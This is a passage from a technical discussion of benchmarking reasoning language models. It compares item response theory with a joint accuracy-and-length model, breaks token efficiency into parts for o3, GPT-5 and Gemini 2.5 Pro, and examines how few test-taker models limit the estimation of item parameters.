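| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 14 | 5,922 | Second | First |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | Third | Third |

Xu and colleagues attribute the Instruct model's move to its longer traces. Its rival solved only one more problem, which is too small a difference to settle their order. Trace length alone does not determine rank, since Qwen3-32B wrote the most and stayed third. Qwen3-32B also ranked below the Instruct model under IRT, even though both solved 14 problems. Jo and Wilson explain that IRT ability differs from accuracy, so two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on problems that discriminate differently.

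The joint model predicted answers to unseen problems better than IRT, with an average error of 0.183 compared with 0.269 on 100 problems from AMC and the two AIME tests. Its ability estimates were also more consistent, with 14% less variance when Xu and colleagues split MATH-500 into five parts.

These tests show that length helps predict which models will succeed, but not that it belongs in a measure of ability. A variable that recorded only whether a model had reasoning training might also improve predictions. Any stable trait would also make rankings more consistent, even one unrelated to reasoning.

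The token limit adds some doubt about the lengths. Xu and colleagues stopped each answer at 10,240 tokens and considered this generous, because human solutions to MATH problems rarely exceed 1,000. Reasoning models can need far more, and one that Hassid and colleagues tested did on hard competition problems. The joint model treats a trace cut off at the limit as a complete trace of that length.

### Splitting token efficiency into parts

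Kaiser and colleagues keep length out of the measure of ability and instead divide a model's token efficiency into separate parts. They define efficiency as the number of right answers per 1,000 tokens:

efficiency = 1,000 × completion rate × correctness when complete / mean tokens.

The completion rate is the share of runs that finish within the token limit. If each problem has a known amount of work, they can also split up the mean number of tokens:

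mean tokens = mean work × mean tokens per unit of work × κ.

The factor κ is above 1 if tokens per unit of work rise as problems get bigger, and below 1 if they fall. For the logic puzzles that Kaiser and colleagues built, work is the number of conditions a solver must check plus the number of changes to the person the question asks about. All models faced the same distribution of puzzles, so mean work cancels out of comparisons between them.

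| | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 98% | 98% | 77% |
| Correctness when complete | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| Mean tokens | 5,869 | 6,897 | 14,416 |
| Right answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.052 |
| Mean tokens per unit of work | 19.8 | 24.2 | 53.0 |
| κ | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

GPT-5 produced 12% fewer correct answers per token than o3, although it was more accurate. The two models finished equally often, and GPT-5's advantage in correctness raised its efficiency by only about 3%. It wrote 22% more tokens per unit of work, which its slightly lower κ offset by about 3%. A single efficiency score would not show that GPT-5 made fewer mistakes.

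The parts are not fully independent. If each of Gemini 2.5 Pro's unfinished runs used about 30,000 tokens, those runs account for nearly half of its mean, and its apparent wordiness is partly a result of its low completion rate. Kaiser and colleagues describe their method as accounting rather than a causal model, and it cannot show what would happen under a different limit.

Tokens per unit of work also depend on the mix of problem sizes. A model that writes 1,000 tokens to set up any problem and 10 more for each unit of work would use 60 tokens per unit on a problem with 20 units and 15 on one with 200. Its average would be 37.5 if half the problems were large and 19.5 if nine tenths were, even though the model had not changed. All 25 models that Kaiser and colleagues tested had a κ below 1, so this dependence is likely to matter. Comparisons between models on the same set of puzzles are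 fair, but the averages should not be applied to another set.

The larger limitation is that most benchmarks have no reliable measure of the work a problem requires. Kaiser and colleagues used the number of solution steps for GSM8K and proof depth for ProofWriter, a set of logical deductions. These counts don't include how hard it is to find the idea for a solution. A model that searches for a long time before writing a two-step proof would look verbose, even if every model needs a similar search.

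The fallback measure of a problem's work is the number of tokens used by the most efficient model that solved it. On the logic puzzles, ranking models by tokens per unit of work gave almost the same order with this measure as with the count of conditions and changes (rank correlation 0.98). But one model set the amount of work for 90% of the puzzles, and removing the three most efficient models from the reference group lowered the correlation with the original ranking to 0.77. The fallback therefore measures length relative to particular models instead of the work a problem requires.

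### Too few test-takers

Item response theory usually relies on responses from hundreds or thousands of people, whereas evaluators often have a few dozen models or fewer. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that the precision of the estimates for each problem depends mainly on the number of distinct models. Querying one model repeatedly reduces noise in its results but does not increase that number.

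Suppose one model solves a problem in exactly half of 1,000 attempts. The evaluator then knows that the problem's difficulty matches that model's ability, but not the problem's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability is one unit higher might solve the problem 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1, or 95% of the time if it is 3. The evaluator can tell these cases apart only with results from other models.

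Each model also finds some problems unusually easy or hard for its overall ability, perhaps because of its training data. If these quirks have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, and a single attempt at a problem with a 50% pass rate adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of a problem's difficulty is roughly

√[(1 + 4/*R*) / *N*]

for *N* models with *R* attempts each. Twelve models with 32 attempts each, or 384 attempts in total, give 0.31. Forty-eight models with a single attempt each give 0.32. Even unlimited attempts by 12 models could not bring the figure below 0.29.

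Related models add less information than this formula implies, because they share quirks. The 138 test-takers in the joint model of accuracy and length include many versions of Qwen and Llama, as well as the same models run under two prompts. Xu and colleagues propose a version that allows for dependence within model families.

Small samples can also make the estimates fail. If every model of above-average ability solves a problem and every other model fails it, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. When Xu and colleagues used only 50 test-takers, the error in IRT's discrimination estimates was 28.8, compared with 3.9 for the joint model, which also used the lengths. With 75 test-takers, IRT did slightly better than the joint model. They added test-takers in a single random order, so the large gap at 50 may be partly due to chance.

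Sun and colleagues also tried the two-parameter version of IRT, although they had only 12 models for most of their benchmarks. It did better on a standard criterion for choosing between statistical models on four mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025, but estimating it led to numerical problems. Versions with two or three kinds of ability mostly failed to give stable estimates.

Sun and colleagues take these failures as support for the Rasch model. The failures show that it is the only version that can be reliably estimated from 12 models, but they do not show that a single ability is enough to describe those models. This matters for benchmark mix because models can truly change rank between easy and hard problems only if they differ in more than one kind of ability.

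Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each model tested by using the probability it assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. In their simulations, adding models scored by these probabilities improved the estimates for each problem more than adding models scored only as right or wrong. Reasoning models benefit least from this approach because they write a trace before they answer, so the probability of the correct option is not directly available from the question alone.
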